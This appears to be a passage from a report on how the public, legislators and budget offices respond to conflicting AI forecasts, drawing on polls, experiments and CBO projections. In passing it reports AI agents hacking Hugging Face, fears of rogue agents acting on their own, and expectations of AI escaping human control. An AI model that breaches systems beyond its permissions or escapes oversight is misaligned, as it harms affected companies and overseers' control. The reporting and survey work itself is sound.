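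Even a well-designed experiment on this audience would reveal little about the public. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument. Many also started with high estimates, which may have left less room for an increase. The study shows that a live event can modestly shift the views of some interested listeners within an hour, but there is no evidence yet on whether the shift lasts.

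### Hearing both sides

At a Munk Debate in Canada in June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a live audience that AI poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the proposition before the debate and 33% opposed it. The sceptics gained slightly in the closing vote, but the change may have been noise. The audience had chosen to attend, so it may not represent the public, and a yes-or-no vote does not record a drop in someone's confidence from 80% to 60%.

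A survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compared arguments for AI risk with and without counterarguments. People who saw both lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. People who saw no counterarguments were slightly more likely to raise it, and the average increase was 1.3%. Both the starting estimates and the changes differed depending on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. These results come from PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, so they deserve less weight than the other results here. If they are right, the answer format could affect estimates about as much as the arguments do.

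In both cases people weighed arguments about whether a danger exists. There is no known experiment in which members of the public read two conflicting AI forecasts with dates or probabilities. There is also none in which the AI forecast stays the same but its source varies, for example between a company head, an academic and a government department.

A suitable experiment could use the forecasts of Ada and Ben, the two invented forecasters who disagree about when AI will do 40% of today's office work. Because both forecast the same event, readers could not put the disagreement down to different definitions. The researchers would randomly assign people to five groups:

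| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | No forecast |
| Early only | Ada expects it between 2028 and 2032 |
| Late only | Ben expects it between 2036 and 2060 |
| Conflict | Both of those forecasts |
| Agreed wide range | Ada and Ben both expect it between 2028 and 2060 |

Everyone would then estimate the probability that it will happen by 2035. Suppose the average is 20% in the control group, 60% among those who read only Ada's forecast and 10% among those who read only Ben's. An average near 35% in the conflict group would suggest that people gave the two forecasts equal weight. An average near 60% or 10% would mean that they believed one forecaster over the other. An average near 20% would be ambiguous, because people might have dismissed both forecasts or given Ben's more weight.

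To tell these apart, the researchers would also ask participants how competent and honest each forecaster seemed, and why they thought the two disagreed. The answers would provide the measure of credibility that Menon and Zhang lacked. Comparing the group that read conflicting forecasts with the group that read an agreed wide range would show whether people dislike disagreement about AI more than shared uncertainty, as they did with sea levels.

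Within each group that read a forecast, the researchers could randomly describe the forecasters as company heads, university economists or finance ministry officials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 1,570 people in each, or some 7,850 in all, which is more than three times Menon and Zhang's sample but smaller than Battiston's. They could survey participants again a few months later to see whether any change in belief had lasted, and test whether people would act on it by offering them a choice with a real cost, such as donating part of their participation fee to a retraining charity.

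## Polls of public expectations and trust

Polls show what people believe after months or years of news, films, conversations and using AI themselves, whereas experiments measure how a text affects people within minutes. Pollsters have asked people, mostly in the United States, what they expect of AI and whom they trust to deal with it.

### Public and expert expectations

Members of the public and experts can sound almost identical on how far AI will advance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. Participants gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best match the world in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five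 days. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Progress in the third scenario is slower than in the other two.

| Group | Average probability of moderate or rapid progress |
|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% |
| Economists | 61% |
| General public | 59% |
| Superforecasters | 55% |

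This agreement may mean less than it seems to. A respondent who had no idea and split her probability evenly between the three scenarios would put 67% on the top two, so guesswork could also produce an average near 59%. The average could also come from two opposing groups, one sure of great change and the other sure of little.

Economists and the public made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Among the public, 57.1% supported a job guarantee and 47.9% supported a universal basic income, compared with 13.7% and 37.4% of economists.

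*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found much more scepticism in Sweden. The survey invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 responded between June and October 2024. It asked whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each of six developments, and anyone who answered "will" then chose the period in which they expected it. The table groups those periods and counts "will not" as never.

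| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical advances | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

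Taken literally, the responses mean that 72% of Swedes rule out something close to the AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thinks is 80% likely this century. But the yes-or-no format exaggerates the difference. A person who sees a 40% chance of such machines should answer "will not", so if every Swede gave that estimate, the table would show 100% under "never". The phrase "all types of jobs" matters too. AI researchers also gave much later dates when asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, and Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made people more sceptical.

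Slightly more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that can do every job. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since a machine could escape human control and still be unable to do some jobs. But they suggest that people may judge each future by how easily they can picture it, rather than by a single timeline.

Anthropic surveyed far more people, and it has a commercial stake in the subject. For Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, its staff and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 Americans in August 2026. They asked about five things:

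- what tasks AI can do
- how much people use it
- how much it does by itself
- how much more productive it makes people
- how long people take to find a new job

According to Anthropic's own economic model, the typical answers implied that by 2030 GDP would be 10% higher than without AI and unemployment would be around 5%. About 10% of respondents had views in line with Anthropic's most extreme scenario.

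News reports made this sound more like a direct forecast by the public. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reported that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost to growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that the public expects productivity gains along with some pain for workers in exposed jobs, and worries especially about younger people and entry-level work. The growth figure depends on Anthropic's model as well as on the public's answers, because a person can believe that AI will do half of all office tasks without having any view on GDP. Anthropic sells AI and may gain if investors and customers expect it to transform the economy, although a forecast of higher unemployment does little to promote its products.

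In 2025 the Pew Research Center published paired surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. The experts were far more likely to think they would one day trust AI with important decisions, according to Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*. However, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, found similar levels of concern among experts and the public about AI's effects on empathy, deep thinking and mental well-being, although members of the public more often said they were unsure.

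### Worry in autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans around mid-September 2026, by which time the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for slower development of advanced AI. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate.

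Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62% feared a loss of control over AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

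The share of people who count as alarmed depends on which answers are included. It is 17% in the Politico poll and 38% in Quinnipiac's if only the strongest answer counts, and 63% and 73% under the broadest count. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so the 73% measures concern rather than how many Americans expect a catastrophe.

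General questions about whether AI is good or bad vary just as much.

| Question | Negative | Positive | Neither, both or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October: is AI bad or good for society? | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Quinnipiac, September: will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Pew, June: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 38% |
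| Annenberg, June–July: will AI's impact on the US over the next ten years be negative or positive? | 39% | 18% | 43% |

The table's first result comes from Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), the third from Pew Research Center (2026) and the last from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew and Annenberg offered a middle answer, which more than a third of respondents chose. In the ABC poll, almost nobody was in the middle, and 42% called AI good for society. The Pew and Annenberg surveys overlapped in June, so changing opinion can't explain much of the difference between them. The questions also range from a person's own daily life to the country's next ten years, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the answer options alone.

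Answer options also affect how many people seem to want AI development to stop. In Politico's poll, 48% chose pausing because AI is already "good enough", and 31% chose continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll may want something milder, so a campaigner who cited it to claim that almost half the country wants a pause could be overstating support.

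The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Respondents were judging whether the pace is desirable, so their answers give little evidence of whether they expect AGI in 2027 or 2050.

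### Party, age and experience with AI

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most measures, but the size of the difference varies.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% |
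| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41% | 36% |

The YouGov figures come from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In these polls, the parties are further apart on the speed of development and on regulation than on what AI will eventually do. That may be because people answer the first two questions by judging the current government, and President Trump opposes slowing down. The five-point gap in the last row is small enough to be sampling error. Despite the wider gaps, most Republicans think AI is moving too fast and the government has done too little.

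Age differences depend on the question. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were also more concerned about the speed of AI development than those aged 60 or older, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But when Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life, young adults were about as concerned as people in their thirties and forties and people over 65. In Sweden, among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner, although the correlation was weak (−0.19).

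People who use AI more tend to worry about it less. Annenberg found that 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people by showing them its benefits or its limits, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. The University of South Carolina also concluded in its 2025 *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* that attitudes and direct experience shape opinion more than demographics do.

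Knowledge of AI has less consistent effects than use of it. Swedes who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.78 times the odds of being in the study's optimistic group rather than its sceptical group, which expected little benefit or harm from AI. But among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, people who rated their knowledge higher tended to expect it slightly later. Both results use self-rated knowledge, which may reflect confidence as much as understanding.

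### Trust in companies, government and experts

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Anthropic found a similar result, which it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In November and December 2025, it commissioned YouGov to ask 51,993 people aged 16 and over, among other questions, whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Anthropic (2026) published the results as the first Anthropic Public Record.

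| Institution | Share who trust it to make these decisions |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Independent experts, the category closest to scientists, are trusted by more than twice as many people as any other group, but not by a majority. Distrust of government extends to both main parties. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither to do a good job.

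These figures don't show whose forecasts people would believe. Someone may think a company head is honest and well informed about AI but still not want him to make decisions for everyone else. A person who wouldn't trust the federal government to regulate AI might still accept its unemployment forecast. Official projections and company forecasts could therefore differ in credibility even though both institutions score low on this question. The proposed experiment with Ada's and Ben's forecasts, which varies who the forecasters are, would test this directly.

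Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

### Why people share the alarm of leaders they distrust

Many Americans fear the danger that AI company leaders describe and distrust those leaders. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

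Fear of AI and distrust of AI companies may go together, because a person who thinks reckless or greedy people run the companies has more reason to fear what those companies build. Anthropic's results fit this pattern, since people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did and worried less about every harm on the list. But these people also like new technology, which could explain both answers.

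A warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests can also persuade people who distrust him. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI threatens human survival. She believes that a company head would warn the public 30% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, because warnings put off customers. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise her estimate to about 43%. If she instead thinks warnings are marketing and that he would issue one 60% of the time in either case, her estimate should stay at 20%.

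In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products appear more powerful or important. People can think the leaders are sincere and still distrust them or think they are wrong. The published totals don't show whether those who believe the leaders are sincere are also the most worried. Even if they are, some may have judged the leaders sincere because they already shared the fear.

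News of actual incidents gives people a reason to worry that doesn't depend on trusting company leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Quinnipiac referred to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when it released its September results. But 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents, which suggests that such reports may not be the main source of alarm. Anthropic's survey in late 2025 also found more worry about misuse, such as crime and surveillance, than about AI "going rogue", though the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

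There is better evidence that much of the worry predates the warnings and incidents of 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% feared a loss of control, about the same share as in August 2025. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life had changed little since March. On Pew's question, 50% were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference that sampling error could explain. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) showed that Americans were already wary of AI's effects on daily life and expected it to eliminate jobs. Some fears have older sources, such as the *Terminator* films, which Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned when interviewed about the AP-NORC poll.

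YouGov, however, concluded from its poll of 18 to 21 September that concern was "rising quickly". That could be true even if the share of worried people stayed level, provided many of them became more worried. Company leaders had also been warning of extinction since at least 2023, so worry in August 2025 came before the latest warnings but after earlier ones. Existing worry probably explains most of the concern in autumn 2026. The recent warnings and incidents may have strengthened it, but the polls can't separate their effects.

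### Why polls can't show that a forecast changed minds

Most of these polls are cross-sectional, meaning that each group of people is surveyed only once. If people who have heard a forecast are more worried, these polls can't show whether the forecast worried them, whether worried people read more about AI, or whether something else, such as a job at risk, led to both.

Annenberg's summer results show that comparing two groups can mislead about whether hearing about AI makes people pessimistic. People under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to have heard at least a moderate amount about AI (89% against 69%), and they were more pessimistic about its impact. Heavy users were also much more likely than non-users to have heard that much (91% against 53%), but they were far less pessimistic.

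Repeating a poll with a new sample shows whether the overall result has changed, but not how many individuals changed their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Annenberg could track individuals because 1,241 people took both its February–March and June–July surveys. The share who expected a negative impact fell from 42% to 39%, which could be due to chance. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.64, so many people gave a different answer the second time, though some of them may just have been answering carelessly.

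Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points. Opinion on AI can therefore shift within months, at least about something that might be built nearby. Interviewing the same people twice doesn't show why opposition rose, because between the two surveys they could have seen local protests, higher electricity bills, campaign advertisements and various AI forecasts.

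Pollsters finished all of these polls before the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic two days later, so the polls can't measure how Americans reacted to that month's forecasts.

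## Studies of how policymakers use forecasts

Officials and legislators hear the same conflicting forecasts as the public, but they also get information from staff, private briefings and lobbyists, and they may have to act on what they hear. In one U.S. House hearing, a speaker told members that some experts expect AGI within a few years, while others think runaway AI progress is decades away "if it is even possible". No known experiment has asked officials to read two such forecasts and then report what they believed. The nearest studies examine which AI-related messages legislators open, what officials expect of AI, and how they respond to evidence and probabilities on other subjects.

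### Which messages legislators open

In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, political scientists Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. The messages contained a story, expert information, or, as a control, only background about the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

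*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The expert messages were more neutral and came with fact sheets.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for a webinar for legislators, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control messages, and stories by 34%. Messages about ethics raised engagement as much as messages about competition.

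These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many responded to the control messages. If 2,400 offices received each type of message and 5% of the control group engaged, 120 offices would have engaged with the control messages, about 154 with expert information and about 161 with stories. Stories would have engaged seven more offices out of 2,400 than expert information, which is why Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

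In a later article, they call the stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but clicks don't measure persuasion. A legislator might open a fact sheet to find support for a bill she already favours, and her opponent might open it to look for mistakes, but both would count as engaged. The person who clicked may also have been an aide. The control message linked only to the think tank's website, so it offered curious readers less. Legislators must notice a forecast before it can change their minds, and the experiment shows that stories and expert information both attract their attention.

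Offices engaged more with the messages in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. All the messages came from one think tank, so the results don't show whether legislators would pay more attention to an academic than to an AI company.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) study AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that early AI laws could win support from both parties partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. They suggest that credible academics help to keep both parties on board, while technology executives and civil rights groups can provoke opposition. If so, the same AI forecast could divide a legislature when a chief executive presents it but not when a professor does. Their case studies cover laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and they think the parties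 have since moved apart on AI.

### When a briefing changes a legislator's position

Experiments on ordinary legislation come closer to measuring acceptance, because they record the positions legislators take. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four such experiments, in which a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators policy expertise about bills already moving through the legislature. It found no significant effect on their public positions in any of the four.

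In an experiment, Adam Zelizer briefed roughly 75 members of a southern state legislature on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each member. This gave him about 300 cases in which a legislator was briefed on a bill and 900 in which a legislator wasn't, so he could compare support for the same bills with and without a briefing. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents the experiment as grounds for optimism about lawmakers.

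The two sets of results may differ because the information came from different sources. A legislator knows that a lobbyist's client wants her vote, whereas a caucus consists of her own colleagues. But the bills, legislatures and timing also differed, and a lobbyist who arrives late may find that most members have already committed. The experiments would also miss a legislator who changed her mind privately but kept her public position.

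Colleagues seem to matter for AI as well. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British MPs found it easier to engage once they saw trusted colleagues doing so, and that more than 100 now support its campaign. This is a campaign's account of its own success, and constituents were emailing their MPs over the same period, which may also have influenced them. Many of the supporters heard the same briefing or followed one another, so their support does not represent 100 independent judgments of the risk.

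### What officials know about AI

Elected officials are often unsure how AI will affect the people they represent. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected benefits such as innovation, but also more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt inadequately informed about AI.

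National politicians were not much more confident. In June 2023, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Both surveys predate most forecasts now in circulation, and some of these politicians have probably learned a lot since.

Members of Congress who feel uninformed often have to rely on the judgment of staff. A writer with Capitol Hill experience argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* that the best way to influence legislation is to know whom senior staff trust. In Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues' *Science communication in Congress* (2023), staff reported that lack of time, contacts and access, along with the way scientists presented information, made it harder to base policy decisions on science. An aide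 with an hour to prepare a briefing on AGI may well use the first credible date she finds and leave out the range around it.

An official may also ask a chatbot. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. A chatbot may merge several forecasts about AGI into one answer, and the official won't necessarily know which forecasts it used or how it combined them.

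Surveys of congressional staff have asked more about regulation than about timelines. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides want a mix of federal and state rules for AI. Aides could hold that view regardless of when, or whether, they expect AGI.

### Security professionals' own forecasts

One recent survey did ask people with policy experience to forecast dates. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents the answers of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The respondents ranged from former under secretaries in the US government to retired generals and admirals, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which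 campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

These respondents expected AGI much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did.

| | Security professionals | Expert panel, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate for AGI | 2032 | 2050 |
| Chance by about 2040 | 90% by 2040 | 25% by 2039 |

The figures are medians for each group. Without its assumption, the panel's 25% falls to roughly 20%. The two surveys may also have defined AGI differently. The security professionals' central estimate is close to Metaculus's October 2032. They may have reached it independently or repeated dates they had heard from forecasters and company leaders. People who expect AGI soon may also have been more willing to answer a long survey about it.

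The survey suggests that people with government experience don't necessarily favor late dates. It can't show what serving officials think in general, because it had only 111 respondents and some were former officials.

The survey also found that 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes the respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control in that time. She may have meant a milder, reversible loss of control, but an official who heard only her remark could wrongly conclude that most respondents expected a permanent one.

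The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of at least 10 million people. A majority also put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. If both questions concerned the same catastrophe and everyone answered, more than one in ten respondents must have put the risk below 5% but still at or above their limit. Officials who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about policy because they tolerate different levels of risk.

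### Evidence and probabilities on other subjects

Experiments on foreign aid and security show more directly how professionals respond to new information. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants said what effects they expected aid programmes to have and then saw study results. They changed their beliefs more when a result was better than expected than when it was worse. They also gave too little weight to the uncertainty of each result, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

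An invented example shows how variance neglect could affect an AI forecast. Suppose an official expects AI to add 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.5. A study then estimates 1.5 points. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, under Bayes' rule she should weight each figure by one divided by its squared standard error.

| Standard error of the study | Weight on the study | Official's new estimate |
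|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 50% | 1.0 points |
| 1.5 points | 10% | 0.6 points |

An official who neglects variance would adjust her estimate by about the same amount in both cases. If she always settled on 1.0, she would react far too strongly to the weaker study. In Løhre's experiments, members of the public noticed the width of climate forecasts, but they saw a wide range and a narrow one side by side. A minister who reads one AI forecast at a time has no second range to compare it with.

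It is less clear how policymakers' tendency to give more weight to good news would affect their response to AI forecasts. In Vivalt and Coville's study, a better result meant a more effective programme. But fast AI progress could be good news to a finance minister who wants growth and bad news to a labour minister who fears unemployment. If the same tendency applies, the two could read the same forecast and change their beliefs by different amounts, because each would give more weight to the part they welcome.

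In experiments published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals scenarios with probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, contrary to a common worry in the field that numbers make decision-makers overconfident.

The worry was more justified when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, because giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were least accurate. A government that wants numerical forecasts of AI might therefore do better to get them from people with a good forecasting record than to ask each official to make their own.

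It is also hard to say which AI policy is the risky one. An official who reads of a 10% chance of catastrophe might think it risky to let development continue, while a colleague might think it risky to slow down and let China take the lead. If both became more cautious, they could favor opposite policies, although both might still ask for more information.

Experienced professionals evidently still neglected uncertainty and were overconfident. The surveys about AI can't show whether professional experience makes these biases smaller or larger than they are among the public, because the two groups answered different questions. Jacobson and colleagues made comparison easier by reusing many questions from an earlier survey of the public and experts. But only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted took part, and the questions were about attitudes to AI policy, so the answers don't show how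 legislators would revise their views after reading a forecast.

### Planning without agreeing on a date

Some policymakers have discussed the disagreement over AI timelines with experts. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol, including two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The others came from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (FAS, 2026) summarises the discussion.

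A background paper for participants described one view that AGI could arrive soon and bring rapid change, and another that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, which spreads slowly. The discussion summary includes a similar range of forecasts, from AGI within the decade to AGI in ten or twenty years, along with the view that AGI is too distant or too ill-defined to deserve much attention from policymakers yet.

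Participants did not settle on a date for AGI. Some warned against basing policy on any single forecast, and several pointed out that experts' AGI timelines had shortened. Participants broadly agreed that the uncertainty itself was a reason to plan early. Many favoured "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whether AGI comes soon or late. FAS later drew up options including war games, government testing of AI systems, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

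The argument that uncertainty is a reason to prepare now works best against a confident late forecast. An official who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2045 can put off preparing, but one who thinks it could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2060 can't. But an official who was sure of 2030 and becomes less sure has less reason to hurry.

Officials can act without resolving the disagreement between forecasters if the action costs little enough relative to its expected benefit. Suppose a war game costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of damage if AGI arrives within ten years, but is of no use otherwise. It is worth running if the chance of early arrival is above 5%, so two forecasters who put that chance at 20% and 60% would both support it. If a larger programme cost 8 units and prevented the same damage, the chance would have to be above 40%, and the two forecasters would disagree. A sceptic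 who put the chance at 2% would reject both measures. A measure can therefore be called "no regrets" only if it is cheap enough, or useful enough for other purposes, that nearly everyone would support it.

The discussion is weak evidence of what officials in general would conclude. The organisers asked from the start which no-regrets actions the government could take, so it is not surprising that participants favoured them. Lieu was already worried about AI. *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes him as saying it could "destroy the world, literally". The Federation of American Scientists held the event under the Chatham House Rule, which prevents anyone from revealing who said what, and did not report how many people agreed. Nobody measured participants' views before and after the event, so it is unclear whether the conflicting forecasts changed any minds.

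The British government has taken a similar position. In a written answer in December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but said that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". An official can agree with that without choosing between forecasts of 2030 and 2050, but can't use it to decide how much to spend.

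The FAS discussion suggested a way to make such decisions without a date. Governments would define the abilities that matter for security, such as automating large parts of AI research, and watch for signs that AI is acquiring them. Expensive measures could then wait for a signal that forecasters had agreed on in advance. Forecasters would still have to agree on whether the signal had appeared. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. This was such a signal, and forecasters disagreed about how much it meant.

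## Official projections and the AI forecasts that disagree with them

At least once a year, a budget office has to give legislators forecasts of economic growth, unemployment and tax revenue, even when forecasters disagree about AI. Each of those forecasts depends on some view of AI, even if the view is that AI will change very little.

### Why a budget needs one baseline

Suppose the US Congress considers a bill to pay $10,000 to everyone who is unemployed in 2032. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so the bill would cost about $71 billion if unemployment were 4.2% and $255 billion if AI had pushed it up to 15%. If each side could pick its own forecast, supporters would quote the first figure and opponents the second. A single baseline prevents this by applying the same assumptions to every bill, so legislators can compare bills even if the assumptions turn out to be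 wrong.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, produces the American baseline, a ten-year projection of the budget and the economy that assumes tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) explains that CBO uses a model of the short-run economy for the first five years and estimates of the economy's capacity for the last five. CBO also consults a panel of outside economists.

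CBO (2026) says it aims to place its economic projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and it calls them highly uncertain. An office with that aim can take a radical forecast seriously and still publish a modest number. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and a 10% chance that it adds 2 points. The median is 0.1 points and the mean is 0.29. If an outside forecaster then persuades the office that the boom would add 10 points instead of 2, the mean rises to 1.09 but the median stays at 0.1. "Middle of the range" sounds more like a median than a mean, and if it means the median, the size of an unlikely boom doesn't affect the projection.

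Congress budgets from CBO's central path, but CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) also includes ranges around that path that, in the agency's judgment, have a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. If the remaining third divides evenly, there is a one-in-six chance of growth above the range, where most forecasts of an AI boom would fall.

A budget office can include a discounted version of an extreme forecast in its baseline, describe it in a separate scenario, or leave it out, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has done all three with AI forecasts.

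### CBO's first allowance for AI

CBO's February 2026 baseline was the first to include a productivity adjustment for AI, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an article by the economist Philip Luck for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. CBO finished the economic forecast behind the baseline on 3 December 2025. The think tank AEI puts the adjustment at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. This is consistent with Fortune (2026), which reports that the adjustment makes output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, since a tenth of a point a year adds up to about 1% after ten years.

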